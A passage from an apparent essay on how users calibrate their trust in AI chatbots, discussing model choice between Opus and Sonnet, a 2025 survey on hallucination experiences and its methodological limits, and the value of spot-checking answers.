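Pay is also a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI. People can sensibly choose the stronger model when a mistake would be expensive without knowing where that model is better. Someone who knew this would use Opus where it succeeds and Sonnet fails, and save their allowance where both succeed or both fail. Testing whether users choose this way would require success rates for both models on the same tasks. Developers may come closer to choosing this way because they pay for what they use and can run both models on the same examples, which could be why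 their choices vary more.

### What users say they have learned

Some users describe learning from chatbots' mistakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of the 187 who had used a chatbot, about two thirds said they had come across such answers. Asked how this affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss.

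Several users described becoming warier through use. One had at first believed, "almost naively", that ChatGPT would probably answer everything correctly. Another decided whether to check an answer by considering how much harm an error would do, how well they could judge the answer themselves and how illogical it seemed. Others relied on gut feeling. 38% said they always checked, 51% said they sometimes did and 11% said they never did.

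Ryser and colleagues call this calibration, but they did not compare anyone's trust with how often the chatbot was right. They relied on participants' own accounts, each given once between December 2024 and January 2025. Some participants contradicted themselves, saying they checked everything but also relied on summaries without question. At least two seem to have lost trust because of the false answer the survey showed them, not because of anything they had found through use. Participants could also report only the errors they noticed. One said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

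One participant said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". This describes reliance rather than trust, because lower stakes make checking less worthwhile but don't make an answer more likely to be right.

Skipping checks when mistakes would do little harm makes sense, but it seriously limits learning because users never find out when the AI is wrong on those tasks. Several participants skipped checks on simple facts and general knowledge for this reason. After a year of doing this, a user would have seen many answers that seemed fine but have little idea how many were correct. Checking a few at random would help. A user who asks 20 such questions a week and looks up two of them would have about 100 checked answers by the end of the year.
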